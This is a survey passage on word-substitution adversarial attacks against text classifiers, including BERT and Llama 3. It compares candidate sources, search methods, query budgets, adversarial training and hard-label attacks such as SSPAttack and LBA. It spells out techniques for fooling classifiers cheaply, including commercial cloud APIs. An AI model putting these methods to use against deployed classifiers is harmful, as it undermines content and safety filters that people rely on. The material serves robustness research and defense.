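Chiang and Lee answer that being a WordNet synonym is a minimum requirement. Even a synonym in the right sense may not fit the words around it, and they argue that a word that is not a synonym is less likely to work. They call the words in the "everything else" group "mostly unrelated", but acknowledge that they did not ask people to judge these words, and invite readers to look through the examples.

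The replacement in "I highly commend it" is a synonym in the right sense but still sounds wrong. Replacements outside WordNet, however, are not all invalid. People in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted 24% of TextFooler's replacements, while only about 9% of its swaps on AG News have any of the WordNet relations in the table. The two studies used different samples, but the gap suggests that a fair number of acceptable replacements are in the "everything else" group.

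The audit is therefore better evidence about wrong senses than about the total number of bad candidates. Even under a looser definition of synonymy, "lineage" would not be a good replacement for "blood" in a news item about poisoning.

### A stricter threshold keeps the wrong words

Chiang and Lee tested how well a minimum cosine similarity between word vectors separates synonyms in the right sense from each kind of bad replacement. They scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines, over all thresholds, the share of accepted words that are valid and the share of valid words that are accepted. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

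| Synonyms in the right sense against | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The vectors separate antonyms almost perfectly, as expected after counter-fitting. The test is only slightly better than guessing at detecting wrong senses, because "urge" can be as close to "recommend" as "commend" is.

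The last score is below 0.5, so other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its true synonyms are. Suppose the cosine similarity to "recommend" is 0.92 for "recommends" and 0.75 for "commend" (both figures are invented). A threshold of 0.7 accepts both words. Raising it to 0.9 removes the synonym, "commend", and keeps "recommends", which will probably break the grammar.

This explains the 43.2% in TFAdjusted's row. TFAdjusted requires a cosine of at least 0.9, so many of the remaining candidates are other forms of the same word. The part-of-speech filter it shares with TextFooler allows such swaps. In the benchmark, TFAdjusted changed "Chavez Recall Vote" to "Chavez Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

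Sentence encoders do not filter out these words either. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each text, using only one kind of replacement at a time. They compared the results with the originals using the Universal Sentence Encoder and the 15-word window that TextFooler uses. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did, and other forms of the same word lowered it least. Even random common words mostly left it above 0.80. The scores for different kinds of replacement overlapped so much that no threshold could have separated good replacements from bad ones.

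### How many wrong verbs LanguageTool finds

TFAdjusted's last safeguard is the grammar checker LanguageTool. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put verbs into the wrong form, for example by changing past tenses to "-ing" forms. On average, they made 4.37 verbs per text incorrect, and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors. It found no errors in a text containing "the computes giant plans to has its biggest headcount".

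Removing the grammar check barely raised TFAdjusted's success rate, but this is weak evidence that requiring correct grammar hardly hinders an attacker, because the checker misses most wrong verb forms. On AG News, where over 40% of the attack's swaps only change the form of a word, a checker that caught all of those swaps would probably lower the attack's success rate a good deal further. BERT would then look even more robust to valid synonym attacks than Morris and colleagues concluded.

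### Choosing the right sense and form

The simplest fix that Chiang and Lee propose is to identify which sense a word has in the sentence and use only synonyms of that sense. This leaves very few candidates. WordNet supplies only three or four per word even when all senses are pooled, and for "I highly recommend it" the rule would leave one. HowNet's larger sets can still include words that match the wrong sense. HowNet assigns sememes to particular senses, but Zang and colleagues accept a candidate if any of its senses matches any sense of the original word, regardless of which one the sentence uses.

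Filtering by context also removes many candidates. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that the language model in the genetic attack rules out 65% of them on average. The original attack kept the best four of at most eight candidates, which would remove no more than half. The 65% figure must therefore come from a stricter version.

Zang and colleagues address grammatical form without discarding good candidates. Their attack reduces each word to its base form, looks up replacements, and then puts the chosen one into the original word's form. If the original is "watched", the candidate "see" becomes "saw". The table shows the percentage increase in grammatical errors in successful attacks on BERT.

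| Attack | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film sentences | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 4.22 | 5.09 | 15.09 |
| WordNet attack based on PWWS | 4.48 | 4.11 | 11.65 |
| HowNet with re-inflection | 1.57 | 2.03 | 10.14 |

On film sentences, the HowNet attack caused half as many new errors as the WordNet attack while changing almost the same share of words (8.2% and 8.5%). Better candidates, rather than re-inflection, may explain some of this difference. The error counts come from LanguageTool, so the true figures are probably higher for all three.

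Re-inflection would also remove the swaps that dominate TFAdjusted's output. "Vote" and "voted" have the same base form, so restoring the original inflection turns the replacement back into the original word. The harmless change from "film" to "films" would disappear too. Re-inflection can't fix "a excellent film" or "regarded slightly funny", because the correction has to be made outside the replaced word.

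### Better encoders and language models as judges

Chiang and Lee also tried other sentence encoders. One, trained on a small collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, was better at telling antonyms from synonyms but still could not tell right senses from wrong ones. Another, trained on a billion pairs of texts, did no better than the Universal Sentence Encoder. The kind of training data seems to matter more than the amount, which fits Herel and colleagues' success with an encoder built from classifiers.

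A large language model may assess substitutions better than any similarity score, because researchers can ask it directly whether a change preserves the meaning. In Zhou and colleagues' study, success rates based on GPT-4's ratings were close to those based on human ratings.

However, judging finished texts is easier than checking candidates during an attack's search. The search may try hundreds of texts and keep whichever one passes the checks, so it tends to find texts that the checker wrongly accepts. This happened unintentionally when TFAdjusted used LanguageTool as a checker. Chiang and Lee therefore advise testing checkers on the abnormal sentences that attacks produce, and a language model used as a checker would need the same testing.

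Language models could also propose the candidates. The only one the audit covers is BERT, which predicts words that fit a position without any instruction to preserve meaning. A current model can take that instruction along with the whole sentence, and could supply "announces" for "sets" in the right form. Its suggestions would need the same kind of count to show how many are synonyms.

### Chinese and Arabic

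Chiang and Lee studied only English. They expect attacks that use the same methods in other languages to have the same faults, but say this needs testing. The hard part of synonym substitution differs between languages.

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and a word may have one or more characters. The word for "disappointed", for example, combines the characters for "lose" and "hope", so replacing either with a synonym would produce nonsense. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) therefore uses a program to divide the text into words before the attack begins. For infilling, it uses a language model that can predict words of several characters, since other common models predict only one character at a time.

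They attacked a BERT classifier of shopping reviews with candidates from four sources. Two of these, characters that sound the same as the original and characters that look similar, have no counterpart in the English attacks above. Four volunteers rated 30 altered texts from each source on a scale of 1 to 5 for fluency and for whether the correct label had stayed the same. The last two columns give the ratings.

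| Source | Success without similarity check | Success with check | Label kept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 81.2% | 56.5% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| Masked language model | 53.7% | 48.0% | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Same sound | 74.1% | 49.6% | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Similar shape | 43.2% | 31.0% | 3.75 | 3.31 |

Substitutes from HowNet fooled the model most often and got the worst ratings, even with a minimum sentence similarity of 0.9. Liu and colleagues observe that most models withstand common synonyms, so successful swaps often use words more distant in meaning. One such swap changed the description of a screen's colours from "terrible" to "mediocre". The masked language model made the common mistake of choosing words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. In a complaint about a hotel, it changed the Chinese for "there is no Wi-Fi" to "use Wi-Fi", although the paper's English translation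 of the altered review keeps the original meaning.

Characters that sound the same as the originals got the best ratings, though they are not synonyms. One swap replaced the word for a phone crashing with characters meaning "four machine", which are pronounced almost identically. Chinese readers are used to such typing errors and can work out the intended word.

Agreement is hardly an issue in Chinese, because nouns and verbs do not change their form for number, person or tense. It matters far more in Arabic, where adjectives agree with their nouns in gender, number, case and definiteness, and verbs agree with their subjects. For example, *bayt* (masculine) and *dār* (feminine) both mean "house", but "a big house" is either *bayt kabīr* or *dār kabīra*, so an attack that replaces only the noun leaves the adjective in the wrong gender.

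Re-inflecting a replacement noun cannot correct a gender mismatch, because a noun's gender is fixed. The attack would have to change the adjective as well, and often a verb or pronoun further away. Arabic also attaches words such as "and", "the" and "his" to the word next to them, so an attack has to split the written word before looking for synonyms and rejoin the parts afterwards.

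## The cost of searching one word at a time

Once an attack has a candidate set for each word, it has to choose which altered texts to send to the victim model. There are far too many to try, so almost every attack changes one word at a time and keeps the changes that help. This takes far fewer queries, but it can miss changes that work only in combination.

### Counting the search space

Suppose a text has W words and each word has T candidates. Each position then offers T + 1 choices, because the attack can keep the original word or take one of the candidates. Any choice at one position can go with any choice at another, so there are (T + 1)^W possible texts. One of them is the original, which leaves

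(T + 1)^W − 1

altered texts, the count that *Searching for a Search Method* gives. For a sentence of 20 words with 50 candidates each, the most that TextFooler collects, this is 51^20 − 1, or about 1.4 × 10^34. At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take more than 30 million times the age of the universe.

About two thirds of these texts replace all 20 words, and an attacker has little use for them because so many changes would rarely preserve the meaning. The number of texts with exactly r changes is the number of ways to choose r positions, C(W, r), multiplied by the T^r ways to fill them:

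| Words changed | Choices of position | Ways to fill them | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 190 | 2,500 | 475,000 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 125,000 | 142,500,000 |

These are upper limits, since the constraints rule out many of the texts.

An attack can try every combination of substitutions when there are few candidates per word and few changes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed five candidates per word and tested every combination of up to four changes on sentences from film reviews. One change was enough to fool BERT on 20% of the sentences, two on 40%, three on 56.5% and four on 67.5%. The average time to find a text that fooled BERT rose from 0.12 seconds with one change to 257 seconds with four. For full-length reviews, confirming that no combination of three changes could fool BERT took an average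 of 107 minutes per review.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Greedy search avoids the multiplication. It tries every candidate at every position, keeps the single best change, and repeats the process on the words that are still unchanged. For the 20-word sentence, the first round takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 queries, the second takes 19 × 50 = 950, and so on:

50 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 10,500

Ranked greedy search, which TextFooler uses, is cheaper still. With one query per word for the ranking and one for each candidate, it takes at most 20 + 20 × 50 = 1,020 queries. (Neither total includes the query for the unaltered text.)

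Trying every pair of changes to one sentence would take 475,000 queries. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimated that 1,000 queries to a commercial text classifier cost between $0.50 and $1. At that rate, the search would cost about $240 to $475. Searching over phrases would cost more, because a text contains many overlapping runs of words and each run has its own replacements.

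Searching one word at a time saves model queries, but it can miss attacks that require changing two words together. In an invented example, a model gives "superb acting and a superb script" a 95% probability of being positive. Replacing either "superb" with "excellent" leaves the score at 95%, but replacing both lowers it to 40%. Deleting either "superb" also leaves the score unchanged, so ranked greedy search places both words low in its ranking. When TextFooler reaches them, it keeps both because neither swap lowers the score by itself.

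In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) identified a condition, submodularity, that limits this loss. It means that a change helps less when the text already contains other changes. When this holds, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible effect. The "superb" example breaks the condition because the second swap helps more than the first.

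Lei and colleagues proved that some common text classifiers are submodular, but only under simplifying assumptions. Even when the guarantee holds, 63% of the best possible effect may not be enough to change the label.

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) measured how much a quick search misses. They attacked a small convolutional network with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose swaps, and then tried every combination of up to three changes. The table gives the network's accuracy on sentences from film reviews.

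| Kind of change | No attack | HotFlip | Every combination | Largest search space for one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 5,136 texts |
| Typing errors | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 1,436,026 texts |

HotFlip missed few successful attacks when the search space was small but many when it was large, so its good result for synonyms may not carry over to attacks with 50 candidates per word. It also missed some attacks that needed only one swap rather than a combination. In one sentence, changing "provides" to "gives" was enough to flip the label, but HotFlip did not find it.

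### Five ways to search

Ranked greedy search and plain greedy search both keep only one text. Beam search keeps the best b texts after each round and tries further changes on all of them, so a swap that looks second-best at first can still end up in the final text. Greedy search is beam search with b equal to 1.

The genetic algorithm keeps a population of texts and combines them, as in the 2018 attack. Its maximum number of queries depends on the population size and the number of generations, so it does not increase with the length of the text.

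Particle swarm optimization, which Zang and colleagues used with their HowNet candidates, also keeps a population of texts. In each round, the attack tries every single-word change to each text and picks one of the results at random. It then mixes that result with the best version of the same text so far and the best text in the whole population. This spreads good replacements through the population, but testing every change to every text takes many queries to the model.

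The table shows how the number of queries grows, and the approximate limit for the 20-word sentence. The population size p and the number of rounds g are set to the usual 60 and 20.

| Search method | Queries grow with | Limit for 20 words with 50 candidates each |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | W × T | 1,020 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 10,500 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 77,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 60,000 |
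| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 1,200,000 |

Doubling the length of the sentence would double the limit for ranked greedy search, to 2,040, and almost quadruple the limit for greedy search, to 41,000.

### The same candidates with different searches

*Searching for a Search Method* separates the effect of the search method from the effect of the candidate substitutes by running each method on the same three search spaces. The first takes substitutes from neighbouring counter-fitted word vectors, the second from WordNet and the third from HowNet. In all three, a substitute must have the same part of speech as the original word, and the changed sentence must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, though the measure of similarity varies. No search may change a word twice.

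These are the results for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search method | Vector neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9%, 61 | 53.9%, 118 | 72.3%, 279 |
| Ranked greedy | 33.2%, 187 | 55.3%, 232 | 92.3%, 344 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
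| Greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

When candidates come from vector neighbours, switching from ranked greedy search to particle swarm raises the success rate by 14 percentage points but takes 108 times as many queries. Keeping ranked greedy search and taking candidates from HowNet instead raises the success rate by 59 points and takes less than twice as many queries. An attacker who wants more successes should therefore look for more candidates before trying a more elaborate search.

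However, the comparison between sources is not entirely fair, because only the vector neighbours had to pass a word-similarity threshold of 0.9. The researchers assumed that words from a curated database would be similar enough without it. This seems optimistic, since HowNet offers "ham" as a replacement for "pie". Many of the extra successes may therefore change the meaning of the text.

Random order did badly in Jin and colleagues' test, which limited the number of changed words. Without that limit, it did nearly as well as ranked greedy search on Yelp with vector neighbours or WordNet, but it changed more of the text. With vector neighbours, it changed 8.2% of the words instead of 6.5%. Beam search changed only 3.2%, so its extra queries also made its edits less conspicuous.

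The choice of search method matters more for short texts with many candidates. On single sentences from film reviews, every method succeeded 17% to 22% of the time when the candidates were vector neighbours. When the candidates came from HowNet, ranked greedy search succeeded 53.6% of the time, plain greedy 78.6% and particle swarm 82.4%. Plain greedy needed only 214 queries, so there is little reason to use ranked greedy search on such sentences.

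Ranking the words first can even increase the number of queries. On SNLI sentence pairs, with substitutes drawn from word-vector neighbours, greedy search used seven queries on average and ranked greedy search used 22, with almost the same success rate. So few candidates passed the constraints that trying them all took fewer queries than ranking the words.

The researchers recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for anything much longer. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search or particle swarm.

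Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, doubt that researchers can learn much about searching from such benchmarks. They found that simple rules based on nearest neighbours needed only about a tenth as many queries to succeed as optimization-based methods did. They conclude that the tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict. If only a few candidates pass the constraints, even a very good search method has little to choose from.

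A better search helps when the candidates include successful substitutions that a simpler search misses. Yang and colleagues developed a variant of beam search that also looks ahead to decide which position to change next. They compared it with TextFooler's search and particle swarm, using the same five candidates per word and counting only texts with less than 25% of their words changed. On film-review sentences, TextFooler's search fooled BERT 33.8% of the time, particle swarm 60.7%, and the new method 65.0%. The limit on changes makes the order of edits more important, because ineffective early edits leave fewer changes for later.

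### What more candidates cost

Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, studied the trade-off between efficiency (the number of queries), effectiveness (the success rate) and imperceptibility (how little a reader would notice). They measured imperceptibility by the number of changed words, new grammatical errors, similarity to the original, and how predictable the text is to a language model.

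One experiment varied only the number of candidates that ranked greedy search could try for each word. Going from 10 to 50 candidates on news items raised the success rate by 19% and the number of queries by 121%. The attack also changed 15% fewer words, presumably because a larger set of candidates more often includes a word with a strong effect. But each additional candidate improved the attack less than the one before.

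Zhan and colleagues then proposed two standard search spaces. The strict one takes 20 candidates from HowNet, requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.95 and leaves stop words unchanged. The loose one takes 20 words that RoBERTa predicts and applies no constraints. They ran eight existing attacks in both spaces and with each attack's original settings. The table lists the success rate and the number of queries per successful attack for four of these attacks against BERT on news items.

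| Attack | Strict space | Original space | Loose space |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 8.3%, 947 | 50.6%, 482 | 85.2%, 314 |
| PWWS | 20.8%, 1,133 | 46.5%, 835 | 82.1%, 612 |
| Genetic attack | 14.8%, 2,965 | 26.0%, 2,159 | 37.2%, 1,798 |
| Particle swarm | 25.6%, 9,147 | 56.8%, 15,261 | 94.0%, 14,804 |

Zhan and colleagues argue that the search space matters much more than the search method. TextFooler's results support this, since its success rate is ten times as high in the loose space as in the strict one. But the search method still matters, because the attacks also differ a lot within each space. In the loose space, the genetic attack succeeds 37% of the time and particle swarm 94%. A success rate means little unless the paper also describes the search space.

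The loose space, where RoBERTa predicts replacement words from their context, is useful for measuring how easily a model's answer changes, but it doesn't check whether the replacements preserve meaning. Its texts do tend to be grammatical. According to LanguageTool, TextFooler's original settings added an average of 1.2 errors per news item, while the loose space added none.

In the same experiments, two of the usual constraints, a part-of-speech filter and a minimum similarity between word vectors, each increased the number of grammatical errors. The effect of the similarity constraint fits Chiang and Lee's finding that a strict similarity threshold favours other forms of the same word.

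### Why cheap attacks matter for training

Researchers can often use a slow search if they only want to measure a model's weaknesses. But adversarial training, which adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data, needs a fast search because the attack has to keep producing new texts as the model changes.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained models for one ordinary pass through the data and then for three passes with altered texts added. Before each of these three passes, they generated altered texts equal in number to 20% of the training set. For their 20,000 IMDB reviews, that is 4,000 per pass and 12,000 in all. At TextFooler's average of 1,134 queries per review, generating them would take about 13.6 million queries.

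Their attack, A2T, saves most of this by ranking words with gradients. The importance of the i-th word is

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇_{eᵢ} L‖₁

where eᵢ is the word's vector, L is the model's error, and the double bars with a 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. One forward and one backward pass give the importance of every word, however long the text is. This requires white-box access, but people training their own model have that anyway. A2T also checks sentence similarity with a smaller encoder that needs a tenth of the memory.

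TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, or nearly five hours, to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Replacing its deletion ranking with the gradient ranking cut this to 8,760 seconds, and A2T took 5,988. The sentence encoder may not explain all of A2T's further reduction, because A2T's constraints are stricter and probably leave fewer candidates to test.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent against BERT, first after ordinary training and then after training with A2T.

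| Attack | IMDB | Film sentences | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 / 12.7 | 20.9 / 13.2 | 25.4 / 11.5 | 53.3 / 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 / 66.0 | 91.6 / 90.6 | 55.9 / 57.9 | 97.5 / 92.2 |
| PWWS | 87.5 / 70.9 | 82.1 / 80.4 | 67.9 / 65.4 | 98.5 / 97.5 |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 / 16.5 | 81.6 / 73.2 | 40.3 / 26.4 | 92.1 / 89.1 |

Training with A2T works well against A2T itself and helps against all four attacks on IMDB, but it does very little against TextFooler and PWWS on film sentences and SNLI. This may be partly because A2T uses close synonyms, while TextFooler and PWWS mostly use words that are not synonyms in context. Training on harmless swaps does not necessarily make a model robust to those words.

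With this training, BERT's accuracy on unattacked IMDB texts rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.5%. It fell to 93.1% when Yoo and Qi took candidate words from a masked language model instead. They suspect that such a model often proposes words that change a text's meaning, so the original label may no longer be right. In their tests on IMDB, adding a 20% share of attacked texts produced a more robust model than adding larger shares.

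### Finding the important words with fewer queries

An attacker without gradients still has to find out which words matter. Ranking the words in a 200-word review by deleting each one in turn takes 200 queries before the attack tries its first replacement. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) narrow the search by deleting larger pieces of text first.

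Hybrid Select splits the text into N parts, deletes each part in turn, and keeps the one whose deletion lowers the score most. It splits that part again and continues until the remaining piece is no longer than 10% of the text, then deletes the remaining words one at a time. For a 200-word review with N = 3, the piece shrinks from 200 words to 67, 23 and then 8. This takes three rounds of three queries plus eight single-word deletions, or 17 queries in total.

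This search finds only one word, however, so if changing that word does not flip the label, the attack has to look for the next one. The method can also pass over a part that contains one important word among many unimportant ones. One variant starts by dividing the text into sentences, so that the first deletions don't cut a sentence in half. Another, Dynamic Select, uses separate texts to learn which N works best for each text length.

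Belde and colleagues report using up to 25.8% fewer queries. Their example is a drop from 484 queries to 362 on IMDB against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The 484 comes from an earlier method that repeatedly halves the text. Ordinary word-by-word deletion needed 425, so the reduction from the usual method is 15%. The table compares word-by-word deletion with the best of the new variants for three of the six victim models.

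| Victim model and texts | Word by word | Best new variant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 425 | 362 | 15% |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 593 | 428 | 28% |
| Llama 3, IMDB | 430 | 415 | 3% |
| DistilBERT, film sentences | 50 | 37 | 26% |
| Llama 3, news | 155 | 151 | 3% |

The saving varies widely and almost disappears on Meta's Llama 3 (2024), the newest model tested. Most of an attack's queries usually go into trying replacements, and finding the important words faster does not reduce those queries.

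The attacks still fooled Llama 3 on 98% of the IMDB reviews it had classified correctly. They could change any number of words and didn't require a minimum similarity to the original. Like PWWS, they took replacements from WordNet without choosing the right sense of the word. The result therefore shows that a newer model can be sensitive to odd wording, but it provides little evidence about close synonyms.

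### Learning from earlier attacks

Most attacks start from scratch on each new text, although a word that fooled the model in one review may well fool it in another. Li and Yang use earlier queries, including the failed ones, to train a simple statistical model that predicts which words are worth changing, so the attack no longer needs queries to rank them. They also use earlier queries to find the direction in which the most successful swap so far moved a word's vector, and try only those neighbours of the next word that lie in a similar direction.

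On IMDB, this cut the greedy attack's queries from 1,134 to 404 without making it less successful. Most of the reduction came from the ranking. A genetic attack fell from 6,493 queries to 212, but the researchers had also reduced its population to about five, so learning may account for only part of the difference.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, do most of the work before the attack begins. They take the 200 most frequent content words in a collection of film reviews and run many attacks on reviews that contain them. From the successful attacks, they build a dictionary of swaps with a score for each one:

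score = C + L + F − S ± ε

C is how much the swap lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, and L estimates the swap's own contribution to the change. F is the share of attempts in which the swap flipped a label, and S is how much the swap changes the meaning. ε is a reward or penalty for the swap based on later results.

The attack uses separate dictionaries for positive and negative reviews. Changing "brilliant" to "brainy" works against a positive review, but the reverse swap does not help against a negative one. The attack applies the highest-scoring swaps to a new review until the label flips, then undoes any that were unnecessary.

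| Attack on IMDB reviews | Success | Queries | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 100% | 104,624 | 482 |
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 107 | 22 |
| E2A, an earlier attack that learns which words matter | 99.4% | 39 | 11 |
| Dictionary attack | 99.7% | 27 | 9 |

The 27 queries do not include the preparation. By the paper's description, the preparation collects 100 successful attacks on each of 100 reviews for each of the 200 words, which could mean two million in total. The dictionary attack therefore makes sense only for someone who wants to attack many texts. An attacker can avoid most of the preparatory queries to the victim by building the dictionary on a similar model. With a dictionary built this way and no practice on further reviews, the attack needed 31 queries and succeeded 97.7% of the time.

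The victim model was also unusually easy to fool. Enhos and colleagues trained their BERT classifier on only 1,000 reviews, and TextFooler needed about a tenth as many queries against it as Jin and colleagues reported for IMDB. The comparison between attacks is still informative, but 27 queries would probably not be enough against a better-trained classifier.

Five English teachers labeled 95.6% of the altered texts with their original sentiment and rated their similarity to the originals at 3.6 out of 5. They often described the texts as clunky or unnatural. Training on more reviews made the attack slightly more successful but lowered the similarity, because ε rewards a swap for flipping labels whether or not it keeps the meaning.

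A fixed dictionary also helps the defender. If the model's owner has the same list, they can use a program to find the replaced words in incoming reviews and change them back. Against the dictionary attack, this restored almost all of the classifier's correct answers.

Query counts were still a concern in 2026. *SEP-Attack* cites them as a reason to search without the victim model. Guo and colleagues sample from the search space to limit queries when the victim model returns no scores.

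## Attacks that see only the model's answer

Word importance ranking relies on small drops in the model's score, which the attacker cannot see if the model returns only a label. For the review about "impossibly contrived situations", the label is "negative" whether the attacker deletes "contrived" or "are", so the attacker cannot tell which word matters more. Most single-word replacements also leave the label unchanged, so the attacker learns just as little from them.

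*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) presents an attack for the "hard label" setting, where the attacker sees only the model's answer. The attack changes many words at once until the label flips, then undoes as much of the change as it can without losing the flip.

### Breaking a text and repairing it

The attack has three stages:

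1. *Random start.* The attack picks 30% of the words at random. It replaces them one by one with random synonyms, drawn from each word's 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours with the same part of speech, and stops as soon as the label flips. If the label never flips, the attack fails.
2. *Restoration.* It puts each original word back on its own and queries the model. It ranks the restorations that keep the flip by how similar the text becomes to the original, then applies them in that order until one would undo the flip.
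3. *Refinement.* A genetic algorithm looks for better replacements for the words that are still changed. The 2018 attack bred texts for a high score from the victim model. This one breeds them for similarity to the original and uses the model's answer only to reject texts that no longer fool it.

Take the invented review "The plot is dull, the jokes are stale and the ending feels rushed and silly", which a model correctly labels negative. The first two stages might go like this:

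| Stage | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | plot → conspiracy | negative |
| | dull → muted | negative |
| | jokes → pranks | negative |
| | silly → childlike | positive |
| Restoring one word | plot | positive |
| | jokes | positive |
| | dull | negative |
| | silly | negative |
| Restoring in order | plot | positive |
| | plot and jokes | negative |

After ten queries, the attack has restored "plot" and three replacements remain. Refinement might then change "muted" to "bland" and "pranks" to "gags", which gives "The plot is bland, the gags are stale and the ending feels rushed and childlike."

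Refinement is the stage that uses the most queries. Finding the best synonym for one word can take 50 queries, and a generation holds up to 30 texts, so one generation can take over 1,000 queries.

### How far the repair goes

Maheshwary and colleagues ran their attack on BERT with and without the last two stages. Each cell gives the share of words changed and the similarity to the original text, where 1 is the maximum.

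| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| Start and restoration | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
| Start and refinement | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
| All three | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

In an IMDB review of average length (215 words), the number of changed words falls from about 43 to about 7. The repair is much less effective on the short SNLI sentences, where the final similarity is no better than TextFooler's.

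On longer texts the attack did better than TextFooler, although it had less information. It cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 1.1% by changing 3.1% of the words, while TextFooler cut it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. TextFooler never returns to a word, but this attack can keep revising its choices until it runs out of queries.

Restoration, however, is biased toward keeping replacements that distort the meaning. It removes the replacements that the flip does not depend on, and the flip is more likely to depend on those that distort the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the first sentence states that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the second that we could reach larger ski resorts by travelling for 90 minutes. The attack changed "ski" to "skating" in the second sentence, and BERT stopped answering that the first sentence implies the second, which is correct for the altered pair.

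Such cases may be uncommon. Human judges gave 96% of the altered IMDB reviews and 92% of the altered SNLI pairs their original label.

### SSPAttack: fewer synonyms to try

*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the random start and the restoration but replaces the genetic algorithm. For each changed word, it samples five synonyms and looks for one that still changes the model's answer, called the anchor. It then considers only synonyms closer to the anchor than to the original word, assuming that words near the anchor will probably change the answer too. It tries these in order of similarity to the original word and stops at the first that works, so it rarely tests the whole candidate set.

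Against BERT on film-review sentences, SSPAttack changed 10.6% of the words and kept a similarity of 0.74 to the original text, compared with 13.3% and 0.65 for the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also attacked the commercial text classifiers of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, using 100 reviews and up to 750 queries for each. The attack changed 7.7% of the words for Google Cloud and 6.1% for Alibaba Cloud.

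The paper's examples suggest that the substitutions can affect human reading, although the paper claims they do not. "Cardboard characters and performers" became "cardboard distinctive and performers", and "A dog waterskiing" became "A pups waterskiing".

### LBA: deciding which texts deserve a query

LBA, the 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, is designed to produce good texts with very few queries. Its smallest budget, including the queries for the random start, is 50 queries for a film-review sentence, 100 for a news item, 200 for a Yelp review and 400 for an IMDB review. TextFooler averaged 110, 255, 406 and 733 queries on the same datasets.

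Guo and colleagues object that earlier attacks settle one position at a time and do not come back to it, which rules out some good combinations. LBA can return to any word that the random start changed. At each step it picks one of these positions at random, puts in a random synonym, and decides whether the new text is worth a query. For this it gives the text a score:

π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′)

Q measures quality, and the attacker can compute it without querying the model under attack. It is a weighted sum of similarity to the original (0.25), reduction in the number of changed words (0.50), grammar as checked by LanguageTool (0.15) and fluency as measured by the language model GPT-2 (0.10). In the printed formula, the fluency term rises as the text becomes less fluent, which is presumably a mistake.

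LBA computes A from past queries. It counts how often a change at each position has flipped the label and gives a position with n flips a weight proportional to eⁿ, so a position with two flips has about 7.4 times the weight of a position with none.

LBA divides the new text's score by the current text's score, adjusts the ratio for similarity, and compares the result with a random number. If the result is higher, LBA queries the model and moves on to the new text. Otherwise it discards the new text without querying the model. Because of the random number, LBA sometimes tries a text with a low score, which helps it explore. Whenever a new text fools the model, LBA also tries to restore more original words.

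The record of past flips helps LBA choose which texts to query. On film-review sentences, 28.8% of the texts it chose flipped the label, compared with 21.8% when it used quality alone.

The table gives the share of words changed in successful attacks on BERT under the smallest budgets. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate gradients from the model's answers. HQA-Attack is a later attack from mostly the same team as SSPAttack.

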